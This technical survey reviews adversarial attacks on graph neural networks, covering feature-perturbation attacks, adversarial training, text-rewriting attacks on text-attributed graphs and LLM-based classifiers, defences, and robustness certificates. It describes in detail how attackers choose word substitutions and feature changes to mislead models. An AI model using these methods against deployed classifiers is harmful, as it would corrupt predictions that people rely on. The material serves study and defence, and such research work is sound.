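Gradient attacks target errors more directly, because they try to raise the model's loss. The fast gradient method (FGM) computes the gradient of the loss with respect to each entry of X, then uses the whole budget in one step, changing the entries in proportion to their gradients. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps, recalculates the gradients after each one, and scales the total change back whenever it exceeds the budget. Both methods work on the real network, including ReLU, and can push different nodes towards different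 wrong classes.

Mafi and colleagues ran all three attacks on a two-layer GCN with γ = 100. PGD took 40 steps. SepAttack tried both signs of its change and kept the more harmful one. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the model lost.

| Attack | Cora | CiteSeer | Cora-ML | PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SepAttack | 17.2 | 12.5 | 57.4 | 43.7 |
| FGM | 16.0 | 18.1 | 50.0 | 47.8 |
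| PGD | **23.0** | **24.1** | **76.2** | **64.1** |

PGD did the most damage on all four datasets, and even a single gradient step beat SepAttack on CiteSeer and PubMed. But SepAttack takes less compute, since it needs no gradients and runs the model only twice to choose the sign.

SepAttack pushes every node towards the same class, which probably explains much of the gap between it and PGD. It left accuracy on PubMed at 42.4%. The largest of PubMed's three classes contains about 40% of its papers, so a model that gave every paper that label would score about the same. PGD left accuracy at 22.0%, which requires errors in every large class.

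Nobody could carry out the attacks behind these results on Cora and CiteSeer. Spreading a squared budget of 100 over Cora's 2,708 papers and 1,433 words changes a typical entry by about 0.005, but an abstract either contains a word or doesn't. Mafi and colleagues describe a way to round the formula to whole flips, by ranking the entries and making the highest-ranked permitted changes, but the accuracy figures above come from fractional changes.

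### How much each factor matters

To check that the attack needs both factors, Mafi and colleagues replaced each in turn with a random one of the same length. The table shows the GCN's accuracy in percent.

| Pattern over nodes | Mix of features | Cora | CiteSeer | Cora-ML | PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | No attack | 82.6 | 74.6 | 85.5 | 86.1 |
| Random | Random | 82.6 | 74.6 | 85.4 | 86.1 |
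| From the formula | Random | 82.6 | 74.6 | 85.4 | 86.0 |
| Random | From the formula | 81.1 | 72.2 | 74.3 | 75.0 |
| From the formula | From the formula | **65.4** | **62.1** | **28.1** | **42.4** |

A random mix of features has almost no effect because Cora has only seven classes. In the simplified network, this means at most seven of 1,433 independent mixes affect the scores. On average, only about 0.5% of a random mix's squared length lies in the space they span.

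A random pattern over nodes also removes most of the damage, but it adds the mix at some nodes and subtracts it at others, and these opposite changes partly cancel when the network averages them. The result therefore doesn't show that the exact division by number of links matters. In the six-node path, an equal change at every node achieves 99% of the largest possible squared effect on the scores, while changes of the same size with alternating signs achieve about 10%.

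Mafi and colleagues also tested an attack that kept $w_1$ but made the same change at every node. It was only 3 to 10 points weaker than SepAttack at the largest budget, so an attacker gains most from pushing all nodes the same way and much less from changing well-connected nodes more. On PubMed, an attack that used no information about the graph or the weights, and changed every feature of every node by the same amount, slightly overtook SepAttack at the largest budget.

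### Transfer to other models

The pattern over nodes is the same for every model on a given graph, so a SepAttack computed on one model should transfer to another that responds to a similar mix of features. Mafi and colleagues computed the attack on a GCN and applied it unchanged to GAT, GraphSAGE, JKNet and APPNP (which spreads each node's predictions over the graph). They measured transfer as the other model's drop in accuracy divided by the GCN's.

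With continuous features, transfer was nearly complete, at 97.5% to 101.6% on Cora-ML and 99.5% to 103.8% on PubMed. FGM and PGD transferred about equally well, so this result isn't specific evidence for the separation principle. High transfer may also be partly due to the attack's strength. If an attack makes every model give nearly all papers the same label, all the models lose a similar amount of accuracy, however different their weights are.

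Binary features gave a different result. SepAttack transferred at 21% to 69% according to the study's text, but the study's results table ranges from 20% on CiteSeer to 73% on Cora. PGD transferred at 64% to 92% on the same datasets and also did more damage to the original GCN. An attacker working from a substitute model would do better with PGD on this kind of data.

### Networks whose linked pages often differ

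Mafi and colleagues also tested three small networks of university web pages from the WebKB collection. These networks are heterophilous, meaning that linked pages usually have different labels. A GCN performs poorly on them even without an attack, misclassifying 38.4% of the test pages in the Texas network, 47.1% in Wisconsin and 59.5% in Cornell.

SepAttack caused more errors on average than the better of the two gradient attacks, by 6.5 percentage points on Texas, 7.8 on Wisconsin and 11.9 on Cornell. Its results also varied less between training runs. On Wisconsin, it raised the error rate to 73.7% with a standard deviation of 2.6 points, compared with 65.9% and 10.2 points for PGD. PGD can make any change within the budget, including SepAttack's, so its weaker results show that its search often missed stronger changes on these graphs, even with five random starting points. They don't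 show that SepAttack found the worst change.

The study reports that the averaging table $\hat A$ has a spectral radius (the size of its largest eigenvalue) of about 2.2 to 2.3 on these networks, compared with about 1 on the citation networks. But the proof of the separation principle shows that this radius is exactly 1 for every undirected graph, whether or not linked nodes share labels, so the reported figures must describe a different table or a different quantity.

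One possible cause is that web links have a direction. If the program kept the directions, $\hat A$ would no longer be symmetric. Its largest eigenvalue still couldn't exceed 1, but it could lengthen a pattern by a factor greater than 1. The formula would then no longer give the optimal pattern, since its derivation requires a symmetric table. The formula doesn't involve labels, so homophily can't affect whether it is correct, although Mafi and colleagues interpret the high values as a sign that it describes heterophilous graphs less completely.

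### Attacking one node at a time

For a two-layer GCN, the single-target version of the formula multiplies a node's two-hop weight by the difference between a word's class weights. Nettack already scores feature flips this way.

With binary features, both attacks then make the permitted flips with the highest scores. If they used the same weights, rival class and restrictions on words, they would choose the same flips. Mafi and colleagues acknowledge that the two attacks share an objective, but report different success rates. The table shows the percentage of targets misled by five flips.

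| Attack | Cora, direct | Cora, influence | CiteSeer, direct | CiteSeer, influence | Time per target (Cora, direct) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SepAttack | **23.0** | **19.0** | **19.5** | **15.5** | 5 ms |
| Nettack | 19.5 | 16.5 | 10.5 | 10.0 | 352 ms |
| IG-Attack | 13.0 | – | 6.0 | – | 154 s |

IG-Attack estimates the effect of a flip by averaging gradients at several points between the old and new values.

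SepAttack also had the highest success rate with one to four flips. In direct attacks on Cora, though, it led by only 46 successes to 39 across five runs of 40 targets each. Its lead on CiteSeer, 39 to 21, is more convincing.

Since the scores are the same, the difference probably comes from the conditions the attacks were tested under. SepAttack uses the weights of the model it attacks, while Nettack normally trains a surrogate and rejects words that would look out of place. According to Ngo and colleagues, a recurring fault in the field is testing a new attack under more favourable conditions than the attacks it is compared with. Much of the difference in speed may also come from how the attacks are implemented, because Nettack needs only a few multiplications to score a feature flip.

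### Training against the formula

Adversarial training fits a model to data that an attacker has already altered. The aim is to find weights θ that keep the loss low under the worst permitted change:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\|\Delta X\|_F\le\delta}\ \text{loss}\left(f_\theta(A,X+\Delta X),\,y\right),$$

where $f_\theta$ is the model, y contains the known labels and δ is the square root of γ. The usual method approximates the inner maximum with PGD before every update of the weights, so 40 steps of PGD make each update many times more expensive. SepAT, the training method of Mafi and colleagues, uses their formula instead.

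An obvious defence would be to reduce $\sigma_1$, since the formula's effect on the scores is proportional to it. That alone doesn't help. Halving all the weights in W might reduce an attack's effect from 0.6 to 0.3, but it would also halve a margin of 0.4 to 0.2, and the label would still flip. SepAT therefore adds a penalty on changes in the output:

$$\frac{\alpha}{|V_L|}\sum_{u\in V_L}\Big(\|f(X+\Delta X^*)_u-f(X)_u\|^2+\|f(X-\Delta X^*)_u-f(X)_u\|^2\Big).$$

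$V_L$ is the set of labelled nodes, and α sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty includes both signs because ReLU can respond differently to an increase and a decrease of the same size. The program updates $w_1$ at every step as training alters the weights. It also raises the size of the change from 0 to 10 over the first 50 passes through the data, because training became erratic without this gradual increase.

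The table shows accuracy in percent. The last row is the accuracy Kipf and Welling (2016) reported for label propagation on the same data split. Label propagation spreads the known labels along the links and ignores features, so changing X cannot affect its accuracy.

| Model | Cora | CiteSeer | PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GCN, no attack | 82.7 | 69.9 | 78.1 |
| SepAT, no attack | 82.2 | 68.2 | 75.9 |
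| Ordinary GCN, SepAttack | 16.0 | 15.4 | 40.6 |
| SepAT, SepAttack | 41.3 | 33.2 | 42.6 |
| Label propagation | 68.0 | 45.3 | 63.0 |

SepAT raised accuracy under attack by 25 points on Cora and 18 on CiteSeer, with little loss of accuracy on clean data. On PubMed it gained only two points. On all three datasets, a defender who expected an attack of this strength would still do better to ignore the features.

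The cause of the small gain on PubMed is unclear. Mafi and colleagues say that SepAT protects against the mix of features but not against the way the pattern over nodes amplifies it. This doesn't fit their method, because the penalty uses the full change ΔX*, which includes the pattern.

The ordinary GCN's result on Cora is also puzzling. With the same budget, SepAttack reduced its accuracy to 16.0% here but only to 65.4% in the test of the two factors. The two tests split the papers differently, but that seems too small a difference to explain a 49-point gap. The features may instead have been scaled differently. Programs often divide each paper's features by their sum. The average Cora paper has about 19 words, so this would shrink the length of its feature row from 4.4 to 0.23. The average change per paper, about 0.19, would then be 84% of that length instead of 4%. If this happened, SepAT's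 gains on Cora and CiteSeer were measured under a much stronger attack than the one in the earlier results.

### Testing a defence with attacks designed to break it

The figures for SepAT are "worst-case" only in that they use the more harmful sign of SepAttack. Mafi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test attacks in other directions, although PGD had already done more damage than SepAttack to ordinary GCNs on all three datasets.

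Training against one formula can make a model less sensitive to the changes that formula picks without making it robust. SepAT calculates $w_1$ from the product of the weight tables, which leaves out ReLU. As the one-node example shows, this product can be zero while the real output still responds to the feature. Training with SepAT might therefore produce weights for which the formula picks a harmless mix of features while other mixes remain harmful. Nobody has shown that this happens, but the published tests couldn't detect it.

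Experience with link attacks gives reason to worry. In *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues surveyed 49 defences and tested seven popular ones with adaptive attacks, those designed with full knowledge of the defence. The adaptive attacks lowered measured robustness by 40% on average compared with attacks designed for an undefended GCN. Almost half of the defences then did worse than an undefended GCN.

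One of the seven defences, SVD-GCN, simplifies the table of links before using it, which filters out the kind of links that Nettack adds. Mujkanovic and colleagues worked out which links would survive the filter and attacked with those. Changing 2% of the links in Cora-ML lowered the model's accuracy below 24%. They took three days to develop the first working version of this attack, but only about half an hour to develop one against a simpler defence that removes links between papers with few words in common.

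These experiments changed only links, because few defences addressed feature changes. SVD-GCN also simplifies the feature table, but in preliminary tests it was not considerably more robust to feature changes than an ordinary GCN, even when the attack ignored the defence. Mujkanovic and colleagues recommend that new defences against feature changes also be tested with adaptive attacks, using label propagation as the baseline. They did not test adversarial training, partly because its reported gains against link changes had come from other techniques.

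Gosch, Geisler and colleagues examined those gains in *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks*. Earlier studies had combined adversarial training with self-training, in which a first model labels the unlabelled nodes and a second model learns from those labels. On Cora, self-training alone produced most of the robustness, and adversarial training without it could make a GCN less robust. The first model had access to the clean test nodes, so its labels gave the second model information about the correct answers. SepAT doesn't use self-training, but its training graph includes the clean features of the test papers.

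When Gosch and colleagues removed the test nodes from training, adversarial training did work against link changes, but the results depended heavily on the model. Under an attack with a 25% budget on CiteSeer, an ordinary GCN scored 45.3%, an adversarially trained GCN 56.2%, and an adversarially trained GPRGNN 70.1%. GPRGNN learns how much weight to give nodes at each distance, while a GCN's averaging is fixed.

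When Gosch and colleagues trained GPRGNN on a small social network against an adversary with no local budget, the model learned to ignore the links almost entirely. This made it robust to link changes but no longer useful as a graph model. SepAT also trains against an adversary with no local budget, so its model could similarly learn to ignore features.

A better test of SepAT would run PGD on the trained model, from several starting points and with test nodes that were absent during training. Even a good result would show only that those attacks had failed. Training with certified bounds avoids this weakness by using a proven limit on the damage any permitted change can do, instead of the damage from one attack.

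## When the features come from text that an attacker must write

Most of the attacks described so far edit the feature table directly, and SepAttack and InfMax use values that no abstract could produce. A real attacker instead writes a post, an abstract or a profile, which a program called an encoder turns into features.

In a text-attributed graph, each node i has a text $s_i$, which an encoder ψ turns into the feature row $x_i=\psi(s_i)$. Cora's original encoder only records which of 1,433 words occur. Newer systems often use a language model such as BERT to turn the whole text into an embedding, a list of typically 768 numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar embeddings. An attacker can choose $s_i$ but has to accept whatever $x_i$ the encoder produces.

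### Vectors that no text produces

Even when the features only record which words appear, it is hard to write text that produces exactly the features an attacker wants. Suppose the best attack on a paper adds "theorem" and "bound" and deletes "neuron". A readable sentence about theorems and bounds will probably also contain "prove" or "convex", and each extra word that is in the vocabulary flips another entry in the feature vector.

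Embeddings are even harder to manipulate through text, because changing one word shifts many of the 768 numbers at once. An attacker who may replace three given words, with 30 substitutes for each, can write 31³ = 29,791 texts, including the original, and so can reach at most that many embeddings. An attacker who edits the embedding directly, moving each number up or down by one fixed step, has more choices than that with just 15 numbers.

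An attacker who must write text can produce only some of the embeddings available to one who changes the vector directly, because most vectors are not the embedding of any text. The best vector attack within a given distance therefore sets an upper limit on the damage a text edit can do within that distance.

*Intruding with Words* (2024) was an early attempt to turn feature vectors into text. Its attack, WTGIA, adds new papers to the graph instead of editing existing ones. As Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe it in *ZeroGAR*, the attacker uses a surrogate model to choose which words each new paper should contain and which papers it should link to, and a language model then writes a text that includes the chosen words and avoids conflicting ones.

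WTGIA did little damage in a later test on Cora. In *Can LLMs Fool Graph Learning?* (2026), it lowered a GCN's accuracy from 85.5% to 83.9%, and none of five graph networks lost more than 1.8 points. The test didn't include the optimised word lists without the texts written from them, so it can't show how much of the attack's weakness comes from having to write sentences.

*Attacking Graph Foundation Models Through Their Shared Representation* (2026) measures the gap more directly, but its attacker edits the written descriptions of the classes, not the texts of the nodes. On citation graphs, word edits succeeded almost as often as direct changes to the embeddings. On two social graphs, word edits never succeeded, but direct changes succeeded only 2% and 0.3% of the time, so limiting the attacker to word edits made little difference. A class description affects the predictions for every node,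 so these results may not carry over to an attacker who rewrites a few profiles.

### Budgets for words and meaning

Replacing one word can change every entry of an embedding, so counting changed entries makes little sense. Euclidean distance is not much better at capturing what a reader would notice. Studies of text attacks mostly limit the share of words the attacker may replace, then check whether the text is still fluent and means the same thing.

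The usual check on meaning is the cosine similarity between the old and new embeddings, which is 1 if they point the same way. The usual check on fluency is perplexity, which measures how unexpected a language model finds each word given those before it:

$$\mathrm{PPL}=\exp\Big(-\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m\ln p(w_i\mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\Big).$$

If the model gives every word a probability of 1/200, the perplexity is 200. Nettack's test of which words have occurred together was a crude early version of this check.

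Some studies count rewritten nodes instead. Lei, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness in Text-Attributed Graph Learning*, use the limit

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf 1\{s_i'\ne s_i\}\le\Delta,$$

where $s_i'$ is the new text. This sets no local budget, so an attacker may replace an entire abstract at the price of one changed comma. Results under this budget are about false text in general, and say little about edits that a reader would miss.

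A fluent text can still look wrong next to its neighbours, and none of the word-level checks above would catch this. *S-GAP* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to rate how plausible each link was, given the texts at its two ends. Existing attacks that change both text and links produced many more implausible links than the original Cora graph contains.

### Rewording existing papers

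In *Unveiling the Vulnerability of Graph-LLMs*, Fan, Zhou and colleagues (2025) presented IMDGA, an attack that changes the text of papers already in the graph and takes their neighbours into account. It may replace up to 30% of a paper's words after the model has been trained. They tested it on Cora, CiteSeer, PubMed and ogbn-arxiv, a network of 169,343 papers in 40 classes. They encoded the text with five language models (BERT, Sentence-BERT, RoBERTa, DeBERTa and DistilBERT) and used a two-layer GCN as the main classifier.

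IMDGA begins by estimating how much each word matters, using the Shapley value from game theory. If a text has m words and S is a set of words that the attacker has masked, the value of word i is

$$\phi(i)=\sum_{S\not\ni i}\frac{|S|!\,(m-|S|-1)!}{m!}\,\big[f(S)-f(S\cup\{i\})\big].$$

Here f(S) is the sum of the model's scores for the correct labels of the paper and its neighbours. Suppose an abstract has only two informative words, "kernel" and "margin", and f is 2.4 for the full text. It falls to 2.1 without "kernel", 2.2 without "margin" and 1.4 without either. Masking "kernel" lowers f by 0.3 if "margin" is still there and by 0.8 if it isn't, so the value of "kernel" is the average, 0.55. By the same calculation, the value of "margin" is 0.45. Exact values would require computing f for every possible set of masked words, so IMDGA samples some of them.

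A language model trained to fill in missing words then proposes up to 30 substitutes for each important word. IMDGA scores each substitute by summing the gap between the two highest class probabilities over the paper and its neighbours, with extra weight if any of their labels flips.

The published formula can't be quite right, because it multiplies the gap by a number greater than 1 when a label flips. If the attack picks the lowest score, this penalises the words that flip the label, and if it picks the highest, the formula favours words that keep the model's confidence high. The program presumably handles the two cases differently.

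If the new words don't flip the target's label, IMDGA also removes links. Fan and colleagues ran versions without this step, which show the effect of the words alone. The table shows the percentage of targets whose labels flipped when the features came from Sentence-BERT.

| Version of the attack | Cora | CiteSeer | PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaces randomly chosen words | 29.5 | 32.9 | 23.8 |
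| Replaces important words, scored on the target only | 37.0 | 41.2 | 32.8 |
| Replaces important words, scored on neighbours too | 66.1 | 62.5 | 59.2 |
| Also removes links | 91.8 | 94.9 | 85.5 |

Text-only attacks misled the model on about three in five targets. The abstract of *GRAPHTEXTACK*, however, reports that attacking text or links alone causes only modest harm.

Scoring the neighbours appears to add 21 to 29 points, but the simpler score also uses a different measure, the fall in the target's predicted probability instead of the gap between classes. A score that considers only the target should, if anything, be better suited to flipping the target, so the gain probably comes at least partly from the different measure.

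Fan and colleagues call the attack black-box because it uses only the model's outputs. But it also needs the correct labels and a gap-filling model matched to the victim's encoder, which is more than many outsiders would have.

### Damage to papers that nobody edited

Fan and colleagues don't report how many neighbours the attack caused the model to misclassify, but their overall accuracy figures allow a rough estimate. On Cora, they attacked 10% of the papers (about 270) and tested on 80% (about 2,166). If all the targets were test papers that the model had classified correctly, misclassifying all of them would lower accuracy by 12.5 points. Any further loss must come from papers that the attacker didn't edit.

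The table applies this to four attacks with Sentence-BERT features. HLBB swaps words and was designed for texts without links. FGSM changes the embedding in one gradient step, and PA-F adapts the feature edits that Ma, Ding and Mei proposed in 2020.

| Attack | What it changes | Targets misled | Accuracy lost (points) | Lost at targets | Lost elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLBB | Words | 23.3% | 5.2 | 2.9 | 2.3 |
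| FGSM | Embeddings | 43.7% | 11.1 | 5.4 | 5.7 |
| PA-F | Embeddings | 70.7% | 18.5 | 8.8 | 9.6 |
| IMDGA | Words and links | 95.2% | 20.6 | 11.9 | 8.8 |

The two embedding attacks caused about one unedited paper to be misclassified for each target they misled. IMDGA's figure is a little lower, and some of it comes from the links it removed. The evidence that changing words alone affects unedited papers is thin. HLBB's 2.3 points are not much more than the variation between runs, and on PubMed with BERT features the same calculation gives only 0.1 points for unedited papers. HLBB doesn't use a paper's neighbours when choosing words, so an attack that does might spread further.

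The full attack misled the GCN on at least 92% of targets in Cora and CiteSeer, but on only 45% to 48% (depending on the encoder) in ogbn-arxiv, the largest network.

### Whether the edits kept the meaning

On Cora, IMDGA's texts had an average cosine similarity of 0.955 to the originals and a perplexity of 197, compared with 638 for HLBB. Three students rated their language at 3.6 out of 5, where 3 means clear but somewhat rough and 4 means minor issues. Fan and colleagues list no scores for the unedited abstracts alongside these, so it is hard to tell how much the edits worsened the texts.

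They also derive a lower limit on the similarity. If the attacker replaces a share ρ of the words, and each substitute has a similarity of at least γ to the word it replaces, then

$$\cos(h',h)\ge 1-\rho^2(1-\gamma),$$

where h and h′ are the old and new embeddings. With ρ = 0.3 and γ = 0.5, the limit is 0.955. This works if the text's embedding is essentially an average of separate word embeddings. In BERT, though, each word's representation depends on the words around it, so one substitution can also alter the contributions of words that the attacker left alone.

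Even when the altered text is very similar to the original, the original label may no longer be correct. If an attacker replaces the most informative 30% of an abstract about neural networks, the result may really be about something else. Errors on neighbouring nodes are easier to interpret because those nodes' own texts haven't changed.

Fan and colleagues held FGSM and PA-F to the same similarity as the text attacks. FGSM misled 43.7% of targets on Cora, 58.8% on CiteSeer and 64.3% on PubMed. IMDGA's word edits misled more targets than FGSM on Cora and CiteSeer, and slightly fewer on PubMed. Requiring real text can still weaken an attack, because a thorough search over embeddings would do at least as well as any text. FGSM takes only one step, so the comparison shows that carefully chosen words can beat a poorly optimized embedding.

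### Which models pass on a neighbour's words

A language model can also classify a node directly from a prompt containing the target's text and its neighbours' texts. Changing a neighbour's text seems to affect the prediction much less than it would with a graph network. Zhang and colleagues compared four models based on graph networks, four language models that read the texts, and five that receive the graph as specially encoded tokens. None had been trained on the test graphs.

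One attack used a language model to rewrite the texts of up to 40% of the test nodes. Another, WTGIA, added new nodes, which changes the target's neighbourhood but not its own text. The table shows accuracy (%) on Cora at the largest budgets.

| Model | Type | No attack | 40% of test papers rewritten | 120 papers added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GraphCLIP | Graph network | 63.1 | 48.5 | 45.9 |
| G2P2 | Graph network | 45.8 | 44.1 | 40.6 |
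| Llama 3.1-8B | Reads texts | 65.7 | 40.2 | 64.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | Reads texts | 68.1 | 41.5 | 66.4 |
| Vicuna-7B | Reads texts | 57.2 | 35.2 | 45.6 |

Adding nodes lowered the accuracy of graph networks by 19.2% of its original value, averaged over six datasets and three budgets. The loss was 0.7% for language models that read the texts and 7.0% for those given graph tokens. When the texts were rewritten instead, graph networks lost the least, at 8.3%, compared with 21.2% for language models that read the texts and 20.3% for those given graph tokens.

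The text-reading models seem to have relied mostly on each paper's own text, even when it had been rewritten, and made little use of its neighbours. If an attack misled a model on every rewritten paper and on no others, accuracy would fall by about 40% of its original value. On Cora it fell by 38% to 41% for the four text-reading models. It fell by only 23% for GraphCLIP, apparently because the unedited neighbours kept many of its predictions correct.

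The averages probably exaggerate the contrast. WTGIA optimised its papers against a GCN, so they were likely to transfer better to other graph networks than to text readers. ZeroG's 42% loss of accuracy considerably raises the graph networks' average loss, while cases where accuracy rose under attack, as Llama's did on a network of history books, lower the text readers' average. Vicuna, the weakest of the text readers, lost 20% of its accuracy on Cora when the attacker added 120 papers. WTGIA also adds links as well as text, so it doesn't isolate the effect of a neighbour's words, though attacks on links alone gave a similar ranking.

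Lei and colleagues found the same trade-off with models trained for the task, and their plain GCN and GAT were robust when 40% of the test nodes had new texts. The difference between models was larger under poisoning. When the attacker replaced the texts of 80% of the training nodes in CiteSeer, accuracy fell by 25% for a language model fine-tuned on texts and neighbours, but by only 5% to 10% for most graph networks.

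Researchers disagree about how well LLaGA, which feeds sequences of node embeddings to a language model, resists text attacks. Lei and colleagues group it with the graph networks as comparatively stable. In *TrustGLM* (2025), text attacks succeeded most often against LLaGA, at rates of up to 46.8% on Cora, compared with 24.2% for a model that relied more on the graph. The two studies used different attacks, so a model's rank may depend on how the attacker writes the text.

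The choice of text encoder also affects how robust a graph network is. Ma, Wang and Yan (2026), in *Are LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks Robust against Poisoning Attacks?*, combined eight language-model encoders with three graph networks and altered characters, words or sentences in the text before training. Models with these encoders lost a smaller share of their accuracy than those with simple word features. This advantage also appeared on a dataset released after many of the language models, so it didn't depend on their having been trained on the test papers.

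### Defences tested against altered text

A defence against false links can make false text more harmful. GNNGuard reduces the influence of neighbours whose features differ from the target's. Lei and colleagues found it among the best defences against link changes made after training, but markedly vulnerable to rewritten texts. A likely reason is that a node with a false text no longer resembles its honest neighbours, so GNNGuard discounts the neighbours that could have corrected its label. The IMDGA attack also made GNNGuard misclassify 98% of CiteSeer targets with Sentence-BERT features.

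Lei and colleagues propose SFT-auto, a language model fine-tuned to detect suspicious text or links before it predicts a label. It balanced robustness to text and link attacks better than the other models they tested. But their main experiments use attacks prepared without access to the defended model, and an attacker who could query the detector might learn to write texts that pass it. Zhang and colleagues tested GNNGuard and a filter for dissimilar neighbours on models not trained on the target graph. They tested these defences only against link changes, and neither helped consistently.

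## Proving that a label survives changes to every nearby node

Researchers tested the defences described so far against particular attacks, so a stronger attack could still break them. A robustness certificate proves that no change within a stated budget can alter a given prediction. Zügner and Günnemann developed the first certificates for graph neural networks against changes to node features. The proof holds whatever the attacker knows, including the trained weights, and covers edits to every node that can influence the target.

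### The worst permitted change

The method first discards every node more than two hops from the target, because a two-layer GCN's prediction doesn't use them. This shrinks both the network and the number of entries an attacker could usefully change.

The attacker may flip at most q of the binary features at any one node and at most Q in total, the local and global budgets of the threat model described earlier. Let $\mathcal X_{q,Q}$ be the set of altered feature tables $\tilde X$ that these limits allow. The method would also work with a different q for each node. A defender could set q to zero for accounts that an attacker is unlikely to control, which would restrict the attack to a few attacker nodes.

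Let $f(\tilde X)_y$ be the target's score for class y after the change, and let $y^*$ be its current label. The worst-case margin against a rival class y is

$$m(y^*,y)=\min_{\tilde X\in\mathcal X_{q,Q}}\left[f(\tilde X)_{y^*}-f(\tilde X)_y\right].$$

If this minimum is positive for every rival class, no permitted change can alter the label. Finding the minimum by trying every permitted change is infeasible. With ten nearby papers and 2,879 possible words per paper, as in Cora-ML, there are about 10⁴⁵ ways to choose twelve words to add or remove.

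### Relaxing the network and the features

ReLU and the binary features both make the minimum hard to compute, so Zügner and Günnemann replace them with looser constraints. This gives the attacker more options, so it can't raise the minimum. If the minimum under the looser constraints is positive, the true minimum must be too.

For each hidden unit, the method first computes a lower bound R and an upper bound S on the input z that the unit can receive under any permitted change. If both bounds have the same sign, ReLU either passes the input through or outputs zero, and the method can treat it exactly. If R is negative and S is positive, the output H may take any value in a triangle:

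$$H\ge 0,\qquad H\ge z,\qquad H\le\frac{S\,(z-R)}{S-R}.$$

Suppose a unit's input has bounds of −3 and 1. An input of −1 gives an output of 0, but the triangle allows any output from 0 to 0.5. Closer bounds make the triangle smaller, which reduces this error. In the first hidden layer, the method finds the tightest bounds for each unit by adding up the flips that move its input furthest within the two budgets.

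The method also lets each feature take any value between 0 and 1, and limits the sum of the changes instead of their number. Changing a feature by 0.5 then uses half a unit of the budget. All the constraints are now linear, so the relaxed minimum is the solution of a linear program.

Zügner and Günnemann state a theorem that allowing fractional features doesn't change the program's minimum, because there is always an optimum in which every feature is 0 or 1. The theorem fails in a small example with one node and one feature x, which starts at 0. Let the margin be 0.2 + H₁ − H₂, where the two hidden units receive the inputs 2x − 1 and x. The margin is 0.2 at x = 0 and x = 1, but −0.3 at x = ½. The certificates don't depend on the theorem, since fractional features can only lower the minimum, but a robust node may fail to receive a certificate because of that lower minimum.

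### Choosing the worst flips

Solving a linear program for every node and every rival class would be slow, so the method works with the dual, as Torkamani and Lowd did in 2013. Every feasible solution of the dual gives a lower bound on the minimum. If that bound is positive, even a quickly guessed solution proves that the label survives.

Computing the dual resembles running the network backwards, starting from the difference between the two classes at the output and passing it back through the weights and links to the features. Each uncertain ReLU adds one free number between 0 and 1, which the program can either optimise or set to a default of S/(S − R), the slope of the triangle's upper edge. Using the default lowered the average largest Q the method could certify by only 0.54 flips on Cora-ML, 0.18 on CiteSeer and 2.3 on PubMed. With the default, certifying a node takes about as much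 computation as running the network on its neighbourhood once per class.

The backward pass gives every feature entry a gain, which is the amount by which flipping that entry lowers the relaxed margin. The gain is zero for flips that would help the current label. The attacker's best choice then has a closed form, which is to take the q largest gains at each node and, from these, the Q largest overall.

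Suppose only nodes a and b are in reach, with q = 2 and Q = 3.

| Node | Gains from its possible flips | The two largest | Among the three largest overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 | 0.9, 0.7 | 0.9, 0.7 |
| b | 0.4, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.4, 0.3 | 0.4 |

The chosen flips lower the relaxed margin by 2.0. If the margin starts at 2.2, the bound is 0.2 and the label is safe from this rival class. A fourth flip would lower the bound by another 0.3, to −0.1, so the bound would not prove the label safe for Q = 4. Without the local budget, the attacker would make all three flips at node a and lower the margin by 2.1.

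The dual reaches the same total by assigning a multiplier to each budget. The global budget's multiplier is 0.4, the smallest gain chosen. The multiplier for node a's local budget is 0.3, which is node a's second-largest gain, 0.7, minus 0.4. The three global units contribute 1.2 and node a's two local units contribute 0.6. The flip worth 0.9 exceeds the sum of the two multipliers, 0.7, by 0.2, which brings the total to 2.0.

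A global budget is easy to handle here because the gains add up. In *Certifiable Robustness to Graph Perturbations*, Bojchevski and Günnemann (2019) found it much harder to handle for link changes in models that spread predictions with PageRank, a measure based on random walks. With only a local budget on links, they could compute the exact worst case efficiently. Adding a global budget made the problem NP-hard, so they also had to use a relaxation.

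### Proof, working attack or neither

When the bound is not positive for some rival class, the method makes the flips that the closed form selected and runs the real network on the altered features. If the label changes, the flips are a working attack, which proves that the node is not robust. If the label stays the same, the method has produced neither a proof of robustness nor an attack.

The proof can fail even when the node is robust. Suppose the margin is 1.2 − H₁ − H₂, where H₁ and H₂ are the outputs of two hidden units, and the attacker may make one flip. Both units start with an input of −1. One possible flip raises the first unit's input to 1, another does the same for the second unit, and a third lowers both inputs to −3. In the real network, the worst flip raises one output from 0 to 1, which leaves a margin of 0.2, so the label doesn't change. In the relaxed network, the other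 unit may also output 0.5, although its input is still −1. The lower bound on the margin is then 1.2 − 1 − 0.5 = −0.3, and a negative bound can't prove that the node is robust.

Other nodes without an answer may be vulnerable. The flips that do the most damage to the relaxed network aren't always the worst ones for the real network, so a more thorough search could still find an attack.

### Ordinary and robust training

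Zügner and Günnemann tested GCNs with 32 hidden units on Cora-ML, CiteSeer and PubMed, with labels for 10% of the nodes. They set the local budget q to 1% of the number of features, which is about 28 on Cora-ML, 37 on CiteSeer and 5 on PubMed. Most of their comparisons use a total budget of Q = 12. On Cora-ML and CiteSeer, q is larger than 12, so the local budget has no effect and the attacker may make all 12 flips in one paper, which can be the target itself. On PubMed, the attacker must spread the 12 flips over at least three papers. Twelve flips are a substantial edit, since an average CiteSeer paper has about 33 of the listed words.

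After ordinary training, the method certified 17% of nodes on CiteSeer, 54% on Cora-ML and 15% on PubMed at this budget. It found working attacks on about two thirds of the nodes in CiteSeer and a quarter of those in Cora-ML. It could not decide either way for roughly a sixth of CiteSeer and a fifth of Cora-ML, and the undecided share never exceeded 30% at any budget on any of the three datasets. The method tests each node separately against the full budget, so the certified rates understate how many labels would survive any single set of changes.

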